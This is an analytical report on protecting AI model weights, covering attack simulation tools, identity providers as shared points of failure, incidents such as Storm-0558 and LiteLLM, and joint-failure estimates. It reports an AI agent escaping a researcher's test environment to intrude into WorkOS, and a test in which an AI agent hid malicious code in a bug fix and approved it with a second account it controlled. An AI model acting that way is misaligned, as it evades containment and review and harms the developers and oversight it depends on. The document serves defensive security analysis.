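
### Dependence from one shared identity provider

Suppose an AI developer runs access approval, release approval and monitoring on three systems that all accept sign-ins from one identity provider. A thief who controls all three systems can copy the model weights. The table lists the attack steps, with invented numbers and fixed times to keep the arithmetic simple.

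| Attack step | Requires | Possible in | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the identity provider | A foothold in the network | 5% of runs | 10 days |
| Exploit a flaw in one system | A foothold in the network | 5% of runs, drawn separately for each system | 20 days |
| Control one system (OR) | Either of the above | All runs | None |
| Copy the weights (AND) | Control of all three systems | All runs | 2 days |

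The thief gains control of any particular system with probability

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

and of all three with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ = 0.0501

Multiplying the three marginal probabilities gives 0.0009, so the dependence ratio is about 54. This dependence arises without the analyst entering a correlation, because the simulation determines once per run whether the attacker can take over the identity provider, and the model's associations pass the result to all three systems.

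In 5 percent of simulation runs, the thief gets the weights on day 12 through the identity provider. In another 0.012 percent, the theft takes until day 22 because the thief has to exploit three separate flaws. A company that evicted every intruder within 15 days would therefore prevent only the slower, much rarer kind of theft.

### Dependence lost in separate draws

The simulation includes only the dependence that the model's links create. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for training automated attackers and defenders on MAL models. It makes the underlying assumption explicit by representing the state of an attack as a set of conditionally independent yes-or-no variables, one for each step.

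This assumption fails if an attacker who is quick at one step is quick at the others. Suppose that a theft takes five steps in a row and the company will notice it after 30 days. Half of all attackers are skilled and need 5 days for each step, while the rest need 35. The skilled half finish in 25 days, so the probability of theft is 0.5. A simulation that draws each step's time separately would need five short times in the same run, which happens with probability

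0.5⁵ = 0.03

The average attack takes 100 days either way, so comparing average times would not reveal the error.

Separate draws can also make an attacker look too fast. Suppose 100 servers have the same flaw, and the time needed to write an exploit for it is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 days. If the simulation draws a separate time for each server and lets the attacker work on all of them at once, the first server is compromised after one day on average, because that time is the shortest of 100 draws. The last is compromised after about 519 days on average. A real attacker would write one exploit and could use it on every server from about day 100. The simulation would therefore overstate the risk to a company that is harmed by losing any one server, and understate it for a company that is harmed only by losing them all.

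The remedies are the same as for other models. The exploit needs to be a single step linked to all 100 servers, and each attacker tier needs a separate simulation with step times that match that tier. CySeMoL's assumption of a single type of attacker had the same advantage as separate simulations, but its results apply only to attackers of that type.

### Tests against human experts

KTH compared CySeMoL's assessments with those of security professionals in a Turing test, in which judges rated the assessments without knowing whether a person or the tool produced them. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites this comparison and a set of case studies as the tool's validation.

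*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a student project, tested P2CySeMoL with the same design. It modeled a real industrial control system in generic form and interviewed five experts, four of whom worked out attack paths for a given scenario. A test this small can detect only large differences. A tool as good as the four experts would come first about one time in five by chance.

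The test of coreLang had a stronger design. It compared simulation results with experts' assessments, training data from penetration testing and random guesses, according to KTH's *coreLang validation*. The researchers expected the simulations to be at least as accurate as the experts on average, especially for complex systems. Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues (2024) found that the simulations were better on average, although some experts did better on particular questions. The simulations and the experts were both significantly better than random guesses.

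This is good evidence that a simulation can replace some expert work, such as deciding which weaknesses deserve attention. It is weaker evidence about the probability that several controls fail together, because an assessor could correctly identify the easiest route to the weights and still be wrong about its probability by a factor of 50.

Comparing a tool with experts is also partly circular when the tool relies on expert judgment, because an attack that no expert has considered will be missing from both the tool's results and the experts' assessments. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* points out that experts' reference models can contain omissions or disagreements. It proposes testing on applications with deliberate flaws, so that researchers have a list of correct answers. Researchers could similarly test how a tool handles dependence between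 controls by building a network in which several controls accept the same password and checking whether the tool's estimate of joint failure matches the results of repeated attacks.

### Accuracy on real intrusions

Xiong and colleagues evaluated their version of enterpriseLang by modeling and simulating one known cyberattack. This can show that the language includes the steps needed to describe a real attack. But the modelers know in advance which route the attacker took, and a single attack cannot confirm or refute a probability.

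To test whether a 10 percent estimate is accurate, researchers would need to know what happened to many modeled organizations with that estimate. If it is accurate, about 20 out of 200 should have suffered the predicted compromise. No such comparison appears to be public for any of these tools, either for probabilities or for times to compromise.

Berglund and Ekstedt (2025) write in *First Person Attacker Simulation in MAL* that data on attackers' behavior are scarce partly because malicious organizations seldom share information, imitating real hackers is expensive, and attacks can come from unknown groups.

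A cyber range, an isolated network for practicing attacks and defense, is a partial substitute. Nyberg and colleagues based their models on one, but trained and tested their agents only in simulation. They made only a limited comparison between the simulator's predictions and the range, and write that such comparisons have little precedent. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests automated defenders that use MAL in a cyber range. This is more realistic than simulation, but it measures how well the defenders respond to an attack rather than how accurately a model predicts the time to compromise.

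Nyberg and colleagues also show how much a trained defender's performance depends on the simulated attacker. With unreliable alerts, one of their trained defenders kept costs lower than a simple fixed strategy did. But the trained defenders did significantly worse against an attacker that had learned from experience and that they had not faced in training. A company that tests its defenses only against a simulator's standard attacker could likewise overestimate how well they work.

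### Google's attack exposure scores

Google acquired foreseeti in 2022 and added its simulation technology to Security Command Center, Google's security product for its cloud customers. *Why (and how) Google Cloud is adding attack path simulation* (Makhija and Lagerström, 2023) explains that the software examines a customer's cloud assets, their relationships and their defenses, then simulates an outside attacker. It can simulate combinations, such as a successful phishing attack on a user whose account has too many privileges. A full list of attack paths would be too long to be useful, so the software focuses on the easiest paths to the most valuable resources.

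Each misconfiguration or vulnerability that exposes a valuable resource receives an attack exposure score. According to *A better way to stay ahead of attacks* (Nydrén, 2023), the score reflects how exposed the resources are and the paths of least resistance to them. It helps a security team decide what to fix first. Because the score is not a probability of compromise, an analyst cannot enter it in a Bayesian network or use it to calculate the probability that controls fail together.

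Nydrén describes two customers who found shared causes this way. One had a service account (an account for a program rather than a person) named "test". Its keys were not changed regularly, and it gave access to storage outside the test environment. The other had a service account that could read, change or delete data in more than 500 storage buckets. An estimate that treated the buckets as separately protected would have been badly wrong, because one stolen credential could open them all. The customer limited the account to the buckets it needed. In an attack graph, this change deletes most of the account's arrows.

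These are a vendor's own success stories, but finding such an account is useful even if the score is inaccurate. An AI developer would still need to model much of the risk separately. The simulated attacker comes from outside, so the results are of little use for estimating the risk from dishonest employees, and as described in 2023, the simulation covers only assets in Google's cloud. Google has continued to develop the product. Google Cloud's *Announcing new capabilities for enabling defenders and securing AI innovation* describes reports that use its "virtual red team" technology to summarize a customer's risks, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a preview of a feature that examines cloud environments from the outside.

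### The cost of keeping the model current

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* identifies manual construction as the persistent weakness of such models, because it scales poorly and the model inherits the expert's assumptions. The models also need constant updating because a company's accounts and connections keep changing. Google largely avoids this manual work because it runs the cloud it is modeling. Nydrén says Google's software scans continuously and updates the results automatically, whereas other tools rely on snapshots.

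A company that models its own network has to collect the data itself. Nyberg and colleagues modeled a network of 37 virtual machines in four segments. An inventory tool listed the machines, users and network addresses, and the researchers added the firewall rules by hand. They generated 30 models from different subsets of the machines. The models had an average of 138 assets and about 800 attack steps.

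They could not derive software flaws from the inventory, so they assumed one for each machine. They also included only one user per machine and assumed a set of login credentials for each user. This may be adequate for training agents, but a model built this way apparently cannot show that two machines have the same flaw or accept the same password, which are common reasons for controls to fail together.

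One link missing from the model can greatly distort an estimate of joint failure. In the example with three systems, suppose the monitoring system began accepting sign-ins from the identity provider last month and nobody has updated the model. The estimated probability that an attacker controls the monitoring system is then 0.05, about half the correct figure of 0.0975. The estimated probability that the attacker controls all three systems is 0.0026 instead of 0.0501, too low by a factor of 19.

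Researchers are trying to automate more of the modeling. ThreatCompute (Samain, Steger and colleagues, 2025) combines language models with attack graphs to assess risk in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software. KTH offers student projects on generating MAL models automatically and on a MAL language for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. Someone still has to check that an automatically generated model matches the network. A team without time to check every link should probably start with those to the identity provider and to accounts that work on many systems, because omitting one of them can make controls that fail together look independent.

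## The identity provider as a shared point of failure

The sign-on service in the example of two approval controls is an identity provider, which checks users' identities for many other systems. Several incidents since 2023 show how a stolen key or token, or a flaw in how systems check tokens, can defeat multiple controls at once, although a few controls in those incidents still worked.

### How single sign-on works

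With single sign-on, an employee proves their identity once, typically with a password and a second factor, and can then use many systems. The identity provider issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the employee and usually expires after a set time. It signs the token with a secret key. When the employee opens another system, such as the one that handles access requests, that system checks the signature and lets the employee in. It never receives the password and does not repeat the second-factor check.

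An attacker who has a valid token can therefore skip the sign-in. Attackers can steal tokens, many of which are bearer tokens that a system accepts from anyone who presents them. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how attackers stole and reused the tokens that connected Drift, a marketing tool, to Salesforce, Google Workspace and many other applications. Stealing the signing key is much more powerful, because the thief can then make tokens for any user whose sign-in depends on that key. An attacker can also get in if a system checks tokens incorrectly and accepts some that it should reject.

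### Which controls depend on the provider

A control inherits trust in the identity provider if it relies on the provider to identify who is acting. Most of the five controls protecting the model weights would probably inherit it. The table covers those five and one more measure, keeping decryption keys offline.

| Control | Inherits the trust? | What an attacker with valid tokens can do |
|---|---|---|
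| Sign-in with a second factor | Yes | Skip the check |
| Approval of privileged access | Yes, if staff use company accounts to request and approve | Request access as one employee and grant it as another |
| Two-person approval of code releases | Yes, for the same reason | Propose a change as one employee and approve it as another |
| Monitoring | Partly | Act under an employee's name and, with an administrator's token, read or switch off logs |
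| Limit on outgoing data | Not if hardware enforces it | Nothing, unless an administrator can change the limit remotely |
| Decryption keys kept offline | No | Nothing, while the keys stay offline |

Companies usually check the password and the second factor in the same place, so the two controls are less separate than they look. OpenAI, for example, recommends that organizations using its products enable multi-factor authentication "at the single sign-on layer". This is good advice because it protects every connected system at once, but a forged token bypasses both the password and the second factor.

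### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that examined major cyber incidents.

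Storm-0558 forged authentication tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer email. But Microsoft had begun to list its consumer and enterprise keys in one place without adequately updating the software that distinguished them, so its enterprise email service accepted tokens signed with either kind. With the key and this flaw, the group could access essentially any Exchange Online account, regardless of the victim's password or second factor.

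Fixing the flaw would have protected the State Department by limiting the group to consumer accounts. Microsoft could also have prevented the breach by retiring the key in March 2021 as planned, since the key would then have been useless by 2023. Microsoft replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. No automatic alert warned staff about old keys. When many systems depend on one component, a mistake during maintenance can disrupt all of them, which gives staff a reason to put off the maintenance that keeps the component secure.

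The State Department's monitoring was the control that eventually worked. Its analysts had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications opening each mailbox with the normal pattern, so it could detect the attackers even though their forged tokens passed as valid. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log that the rule used. Few other victims could have caught them this way, because Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium license. Despite the State Department's monitoring, the attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

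The number of affected mailboxes understates how much depended on the key. According to the Board, the group could also have used it to enter other Microsoft applications and some made by other companies. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to reduce the risk of detection. After Microsoft revoked the key in late June, the group almost immediately turned to phishing, which meant trying to defeat controls one target at a time.

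Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the key was stolen when the review ended in March 2024. This makes the probability of a repeat hard to estimate, because an analyst cannot check whether the same method would still work.

The Board's recommendations would change different parts of a Bayesian network:

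- Keeping signing keys in isolated systems makes theft less likely.
- Replacing keys automatically and often shortens the time for which a stolen key works.
- Giving each customer a separate key reduces the number of systems that one theft affects.
- Recording every token when the provider issues it lets a system reject a correctly signed token that the provider never issued.
- Binding a token to one request or session makes a stolen token much less useful.

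At least one major cloud company already used each of these measures. But recording tokens does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider, so an AI developer's own storage might be able to reject a forged token that a supplier's application would accept.

### A flaw that no customer could have fixed

Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to improve its basic security. But in July 2025 a researcher found another serious flaw, this time in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organizations. An attacker could have used the flaw to impersonate any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any organization that relied on Entra ID. The researcher describes the flaw in *One Token to rule them all* (2025), and Microsoft registered it as CVE-2025-55241.

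Microsoft's services used undocumented internal tokens to act on behalf of users, and an old interface for managing Entra ID did not properly check which organization those tokens came from. The researcher could therefore use a token from one test organization to act as an administrator of another.

Several controls would have failed together. The rules that customers set for sign-ins did not apply to these tokens. An attacker impersonating an administrator could have created accounts and given them any privilege. Reading an organization's user details, permissions and security policies left no record. Changes usually left one, but under a real administrator's name. No setting available to customers would have prevented this, so an organization could have tested each of its controls thoroughly and still missed the problem.

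Microsoft fixed the flaw within three days of receiving the report and found no sign in its internal data that anyone had abused it. The system's logs were incomplete, so this finding is somewhat less reassuring than it would otherwise be. The case is therefore evidence that a shared cause of failure existed, but not that attackers used it to defeat anyone's controls.

In both the 2023 and 2025 flaws, a Microsoft service accepted tokens that should have worked only for a different group of customers. The researcher thinks an attacker in the public cloud probably could not have reached Microsoft's separate national clouds, which have their own signing keys. This supports the Board's case for limiting what each key can give access to.

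### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source program that AI developers use to send requests to many different language models. On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version that stole cloud logins, AI access keys and other secrets from people who installed it. This was the second such attack that year (Markovic, 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*). The first was on March 24 (HiddenLayer, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*). *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account of what went wrong in October.

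The attack traces back to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys to revoke, but nobody revoked the master key. On October 10 the attacker used it to enter the platform and take a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The platform needed a token so that its agents could propose code changes, but the one it had belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organization and carried all the owner's powers.

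This token counted as proof that the owner had already passed the second-factor check. GitHub normally asks for the second factor again before sensitive actions, but not from someone using this kind of token, so the attacker never had to defeat the second factor.

With the owner's access, the attacker obtained similar tokens belonging to two engineers. Posing as an engineer, the attacker tried to change the settings that determined where the release system got its code, but could not get the change approved because LiteLLM tightly limited approvals there. The attacker then used the owner's token, which allowed changes to the approval rules, to override and disable the restriction.

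The last obstacle was release approval. Normally an authorized engineer started a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it temporarily wanted to release more often. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's, which worked because the system could check only that two accounts were used, not that two people were using them. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, also reports that the attacker used stolen tokens for both steps.

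Jensen and Wang point out that even if the rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the logs. The device requirement might therefore have made the attack easier to notice, but not impossible. It would have been independent of GitHub accounts only if no GitHub account could switch it off.

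Monitoring also failed for most of the attack. The attacker had owner-level access for 11 days before releasing the malicious version. LiteLLM became aware of that version more than an hour after it appeared, and staff blocked the main download within about another half hour. Users had downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

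Martin also quotes LiteLLM's first incident report, which said the attacker exploited "multiple independent security controls". The later account does not support the word "independent". The second factor, the restriction on changes and the two-person approval all relied on GitHub accounts, and the owner's token could bypass or alter each of them.

### A similar break-in with a different result

In November 2026 the password manager company 1Password began investigating signs that an attacker had gained access to an employee's corporate GitHub account. The attacker used the account to push malicious code to the company's internal services and copied some customers' names and email addresses. According to 1Password (2026), customers' stored passwords remained safe because the company does not have the keys that protect them. An attacker therefore cannot obtain those keys by taking over an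 employee's account.

An AI developer can only partly copy this design because it has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Offline keys could protect backups and retired models. A hardware limit on outgoing data is probably the closest equivalent for weights in use.

Neither GitHub case involved a reported failure of GitHub itself. A Bayesian network whose only shared cause was "identity provider compromised" would therefore have missed both. That node would be better with several states, defined by what the attacker has obtained.

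| What the attacker has | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One employee's account | Acting as that employee | 1Password |
| Tokens for two employees | Requesting and approving the same action | LiteLLM |
| An owner's or administrator's token | Changing the rules that other controls enforce | LiteLLM |
| A signing key, or a flaw in how systems check tokens | Acting as anyone whom the key or flaw covers | Storm-0558, CVE-2025-55241 |

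The compromises in the lower rows are probably rarer, but they defeat more controls. An attacker with a single engineer's account may be able to do little against two-person approval, while an attacker with an owner's token may be able to remove it. An analyst who combined all the rows into a single "compromised" state would have to use one failure probability for both cases.

### What the WorkOS intrusion reached

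The October 2026 intrusion at WorkOS, which sells sign-on services, looks like a good example of an identity provider failing. The headline of a Russian news report, *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (Antipov, 2026), describes WorkOS as the company that guards the entrance to OpenAI and Anthropic. WorkOS also sells multi-factor authentication, access control and audit logs, so a break-in to those services could weaken several of a customer's controls at once.

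The intruder did not get that far. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports no evidence of access to the company's production services or application data. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) adds that an independent forensics firm confirmed that the incident affected only sales and customer support data. The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's testing environment. An estimate for an AI developer should not count this incident as a case in which an identity provider's failure defeated its customers' controls.

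The agent got in through an internal sales tool that was open to the internet by mistake, accepted a weak credential and did not limit how fast anyone could extract records. Monitoring missed the first access on October 25, and WorkOS discovered the intrusion only on October 30, after an employee noticed unusual activity. These four weaknesses apparently had a common origin in too little central management. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger standard controls, but had not yet moved this one.

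### When centralizing is worth the added dependence

Central identity management can improve every control that uses it. A company can require a second factor on all its systems, close a former employee's accounts in one step and look for suspicious sign-ins across all its systems. Okta (2026), an identity provider, reports that it detected and blocked more than 1.5 billion identity-based attacks in three months of 2025. This figure comes from Okta's internal data and does not measure how many of the attacks would otherwise have succeeded. But few companies could watch for attacks on that scale by themselves.

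Central control also makes recovery faster. Microsoft could stop the forged tokens by invalidating one key, whereas LiteLLM decided to revoke every token for every internal system and supplier.

Diversity can even be harmful in the software that checks tokens. Microsoft used several software libraries, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that this made correct checking harder to enforce and repairs more complex. The Board recommends that each cloud company use the same libraries throughout its services. If each library checks tokens for a different system, an attacker with a forged token can get in when any one of them fails to reject it. Using different libraries would help if the same token had to pass all of them.

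The same distinction helps a company decide when to centralize sign-in. A company may have hundreds of internal tools, any one of which could expose something valuable. Consistent sign-in rules reduce the chance that one of them is as weak as the WorkOS sales tool. Central management is usually better for these tools, although a failure of the provider could expose many of them at once.

The case is weaker for a layered defense, where the thief has to defeat every control. Suppose that n separately managed controls all fail together with probability J. Under central management, an attacker compromises the provider with probability c and defeats them all. Otherwise each control fails independently with a lower probability q than before. The probability of joint failure is then

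P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Centralizing reduces the risk only if this is less than J. Even if centralizing made every control perfect in all other attacks (q = 0), c would still have to be less than J, which is hard to achieve if the separate controls are close to independent. In practice, J may be much larger than the product of the marginal failure probabilities, because employees reuse passwords and one administrator may look after several systems. Centralizing therefore adds less risk for a company whose separate controls already share many weaknesses.

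The answer also depends on the attacker. Central sign-in rules should help most against amateurs and criminals who look for weak passwords and forgotten accounts. A leading state agency has the resources to look for a signing key or an unknown flaw, so c is likely to be higher for that tier, and stronger sign-in rules may help less. Risk estimates for model weights should therefore compare the two designs separately for each attacker tier.

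For most AI developers, the best arrangement is probably central identity management for ordinary work, plus at least one control protecting the weights that no account at the provider can change. One example is a hardware limit on outgoing data that can only be changed in person. A thief who compromised the provider would still have to defeat that control. The main difficulty is keeping such a control in place, because being unable to adjust it remotely is inconvenient. LiteLLM, for example, relaxed its device requirement to speed up releases. Approving a second device might also have sped up releases, without letting any two engineers' accounts approve one.

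## A worked estimate for an AI developer's layered defenses

The estimate that a thief defeats all five controls in 1 in 100,000 attacks leaves out the identity provider. This omission matters if several of the controls rely on the same provider, an attacker who compromises the provider can defeat most of them, and such a compromise is more likely than all those controls failing separately in one attack. If any of these conditions is false, multiplying the controls' failure probabilities may do little harm, at least as far as the provider is concerned.

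AI developers have published enough about their security for an outsider to check part of this, but they have not published any probabilities. The model below therefore uses invented inputs to compare the probability of a compromise with that of separate failures, and its numbers do not describe any real company.

### Whether the controls share a provider

The closest public match to the five controls is in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how the company protects the weights of its more capable models. Anthropic had added more than 100 controls by then, some of which are similar to those in the example.

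| Control in the example | What Anthropic described in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sign-in with a second factor | Hardware keys and single sign-on |
| Approval of privileged access | A physical key, a written reason and a second person's authorization, which expires automatically |
| Two-person approval of code releases | Additional reviews of some changes, signed code and designated owners for critical parts |
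| Monitoring | Central logging with automated alerts |
| Limit on outgoing data | Preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold weights |

Single sign-on is on the list, but Anthropic does not say which of the other measures use it for sign-in. The approval system must identify both the requester and the approver, and the single sign-on service is the obvious way to do that.

OpenAI was more specific in 2024. Its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says that Microsoft's Entra ID was the "identity foundation" of its research systems. A researcher found a serious flaw in Entra ID a year later. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI also used Entra ID to detect anomalies, so sign-in and at least part of monitoring depended on the same service. OpenAI also required several people to approve infrastructure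 changes and had built its own tool for granting temporary access. It may have changed any of this since.

A more recent job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes one team that builds the access systems protecting model weights, customer data and critical systems in several clouds. This suggests that the controls share designers, but not necessarily a provider, because one team can run several unconnected sign-on systems.

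The trend in security design also supports the premise. In a May 2025 statement on its work with foreign governments, OpenAI promised a "zero-trust architecture", in which systems check every request, even those from inside the company's network. This is good practice, but it increases reliance on the service that verifies each request. In the same statement, OpenAI promised defense in depth but did not mention what the layers have in common.

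The premise is therefore well supported for sign-in and likely for both kinds of approval. The public documents are inconclusive for monitoring and the limit on outgoing data.

### What a compromised provider would defeat

Anthropic says two-party control makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights, but a compromised provider can give an attacker two accounts. The attacker could also be an AI agent. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's second risk report, describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent hid the code in a real bug fix and used a second account under its control to approve the change.

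Other controls might still stop an attacker who has stolen credentials. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on model weights, three of which are aimed at this threat. Systems that contain weights accept sign-ins only from approved company devices. They reject sensitive operations requested from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour.

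How much these controls help depends on what the thief has. A thief using a stolen token from a rented server abroad would probably fail to get in, but one working through an employee's laptop inside the company's network might pass both the device and location checks. Hourly sign-ins shorten the life of a stolen token but do little against a stolen signing key. An administrator's token might let the thief edit the rules, as happened at LiteLLM. Anthropic's list does not include who can change the device and location rules or how they sign in to do it.

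Dalton, an expert quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, says that an attacking AI agent is limited by the privileges it can obtain and the systems it can communicate with. The identity provider grants the privileges, and the network layout determines which systems the agent can reach. Network controls are therefore more likely to survive a compromise of the identity provider, provided that an ordinary administrator's account can't change the network layout.

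Of the five controls, the limit on outgoing data is the best candidate for an independent layer. Anthropic expects that its limits will eventually be low enough to make theft very difficult before someone notices, even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. That is close to RAND's test for independence. In May 2025 the limits were not yet that low, and Anthropic called the control experimental.

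### What the public documents leave out

An outsider cannot draw the arrows of a Bayesian network for any of these companies. Anthropic redacted part of the entry on two-party control in February. According to rud.is, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report without saying which six. Anthropic also redacted its safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections, though all full-time employees can read the full version.

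A 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. Casar to Anthropic complains that the company had not fully answered several questions, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

A developer can reasonably keep secret any document showing which components its controls share, since few documents would be more useful to a thief. But the usual formats for describing security would omit this information even if nothing were secret. RAND's list of controls for model weights, for example, has no column for the components each control relies on.

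Companies sometimes disclose a missing layer after an incident. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, to contain models during cybersecurity tests. The disclosure did not concern defenses against thieves breaking in.

A control and its monitoring can also fail together without an attacker or a fault in the identity provider. According to rud.is, a setting switched off Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons for eleven months, for traffic from about 50,000 contractors who were giving feedback on the company's models. The same setting switched off the logging of alerts, so nobody saw a record of what the filters would have caught. A later review found no evidence of worrying misuse.

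### The five-control network

Suppose sign-in, access approval, release approval and monitoring all depend on the identity provider, while hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data. The network has an arrow from the provider to each of the first four controls and none to the limit.

An attacker compromises the provider in 2 percent of attacks, and each dependent control then fails with probability 0.9. To keep its marginal failure probability at 0.1, each must fail in the remaining attacks with probability

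(0.1 − 0.02 × 0.9) / 0.98 = 0.084

The limit fails with probability 0.1 in either case. The probability that all five fail is then

0.1 × (0.02 × 0.9⁴ + 0.98 × 0.084⁴) = 0.0013

or about 1 in 760. The dependence ratio is about 130. If 100 such attacks took place in a year, independently of one another, the chance of losing the weights would be about 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 1,000.

In this model, more than 99 percent of successful thefts involve a compromised provider. Once the provider is compromised, the thief has a 66 percent chance of defeating all four dependent controls, and the limit on outgoing data is almost the only remaining barrier. If the limit also depends on the provider, perhaps because an administrator can change it remotely, the probability of joint failure rises to 0.012 and the dependence ratio to about 1,180, although the phi coefficient between any two controls is still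 only 0.145.

The remaining premise was that a compromise is likelier than separate failure. In the network, the two routes past the four dependent controls are equally likely when the provider's probability of compromise is roughly

(0.1 / 0.9)⁴ = 1 in 6,600

Below that figure, the multiplied estimate is too low by less than a factor of two, and above it, compromise of the provider accounts for most of the risk. The 1 in 100,000 estimate is therefore roughly right only if the provider fails against no more than about one in 6,600 attacks of the kind that defeat an ordinary control one time in ten. That is a lot to assume of a service that thousands of outsiders can reach over the internet, even though identity providers are better defended than most systems.

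### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. Every control keeps its marginal failure probability of 0.1 throughout.

| Assumption | All five fail | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0013 | 130 |
| Provider compromised with probability 0.001 | 0.000075 | 7.5 |
| Provider compromised with probability 0.05 | 0.0033 | 330 |
| Dependent controls then fail with probability 0.5 | 0.00013 | 13 |
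| Dependent controls then fail with probability 0.3 | 0.000024 | 2.4 |
| Only two controls depend on the provider | 0.000023 | 2.3 |
| Only three controls depend on the provider | 0.00015 | 15 |
| All five controls depend on the provider | 0.012 | 1,180 |

The risk depends more on what a compromise defeats than on how often one happens, because the probability of compromise enters the calculation once and the 0.9 enters four times. Cutting the 0.9 to a third reduces the risk more than cutting the probability of compromise to a twentieth. The device and location checks on Anthropic's list could therefore reduce the risk a great deal if they work against someone who controls the provider. Outsiders know less about this than about any other part of the estimate.

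Each additional dependent control raises the risk by a factor of between six and nine. A compromised provider weakens monitoring but may not defeat it. If monitoring fails with probability 0.5 after a compromise and the other three dependent controls still each fail with probability 0.9, the dependence ratio falls from 130 to 73, but the multiplied figure remains far too low.

The network still assumes that nothing else links the controls. A residual β like the one nuclear engineers use would push every row up.

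### Weaker and stronger attackers

The inputs so far describe an average attack. The next table models two attackers with separate Bayesian networks, each again with four dependent controls that fail with probability 0.9 after a compromise.

| | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises the provider | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Defeats a control in other ways | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Product of the marginal probabilities | 0.00000003 | 0.005 |
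| Probability that all five fail | 0.00004 | 0.022 |
| Dependence ratio | 1,300 | 4 |

The stronger attacker is more than 500 times as likely to get the weights but has a far lower dependence ratio. The ratio divides the probability that all the controls fail together by the product of their individual failure probabilities. For the stronger attacker, that product is already 1 in 200 because each control fails so often. The limit on outgoing data stops 70 percent of these attacks regardless of the other controls, so the probability of joint failure cannot exceed 0.3 and the ratio cannot exceed 60.

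For the weaker attacker, multiplying the controls' failure probabilities gives about a 1 in 33 million chance of theft. Almost any shared cause of failure is more likely than that, so including one raises the estimate by a very large factor, even though theft remains improbable.

A high ratio therefore means that multiplication gave a badly wrong answer, but the weights may still be in little danger. To decide what to fix, a company should look at the difference between the two probabilities. This difference is 0.017 for the stronger attacker, over 400 times that for the weaker one.

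If the two attackers were combined into one estimate and one attack in ten came from the stronger attacker, the ratio calculated from pooled failure rates would be about 2,200. This is higher than for either attacker alone, because skill would then act as a second shared cause of failure. The stronger attacker would account for 98 percent of the thefts.

Developers' published targets mostly concern weaker attackers. Anthropic says its protections for weights are meant to stop most non-state attackers, and that nation-state attackers with new chains of unknown flaws are out of scope. According to rud.is, the August report adds that no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. A list of ten controls therefore should not be read as a claim about the right-hand column.

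### Comparing remedies

A sixth control's position in the network matters more than its strength. All other inputs in the table are unchanged. A new control outside the provider fails with probability 0.1 in the original network and 0.3 against the stronger attacker.

| Remedy | Original network | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0013 | 0.022 |
| Add a control behind the same provider | 10% lower | 16% lower |
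| Add a control outside the provider | 90% lower | 70% lower |
| Halve the probability of compromising the provider | 50% lower | 44% lower |
| Cut that probability to a tenth | 90% lower | 80% lower |
| Move one of the four dependent controls outside | 90% lower | 60% lower |

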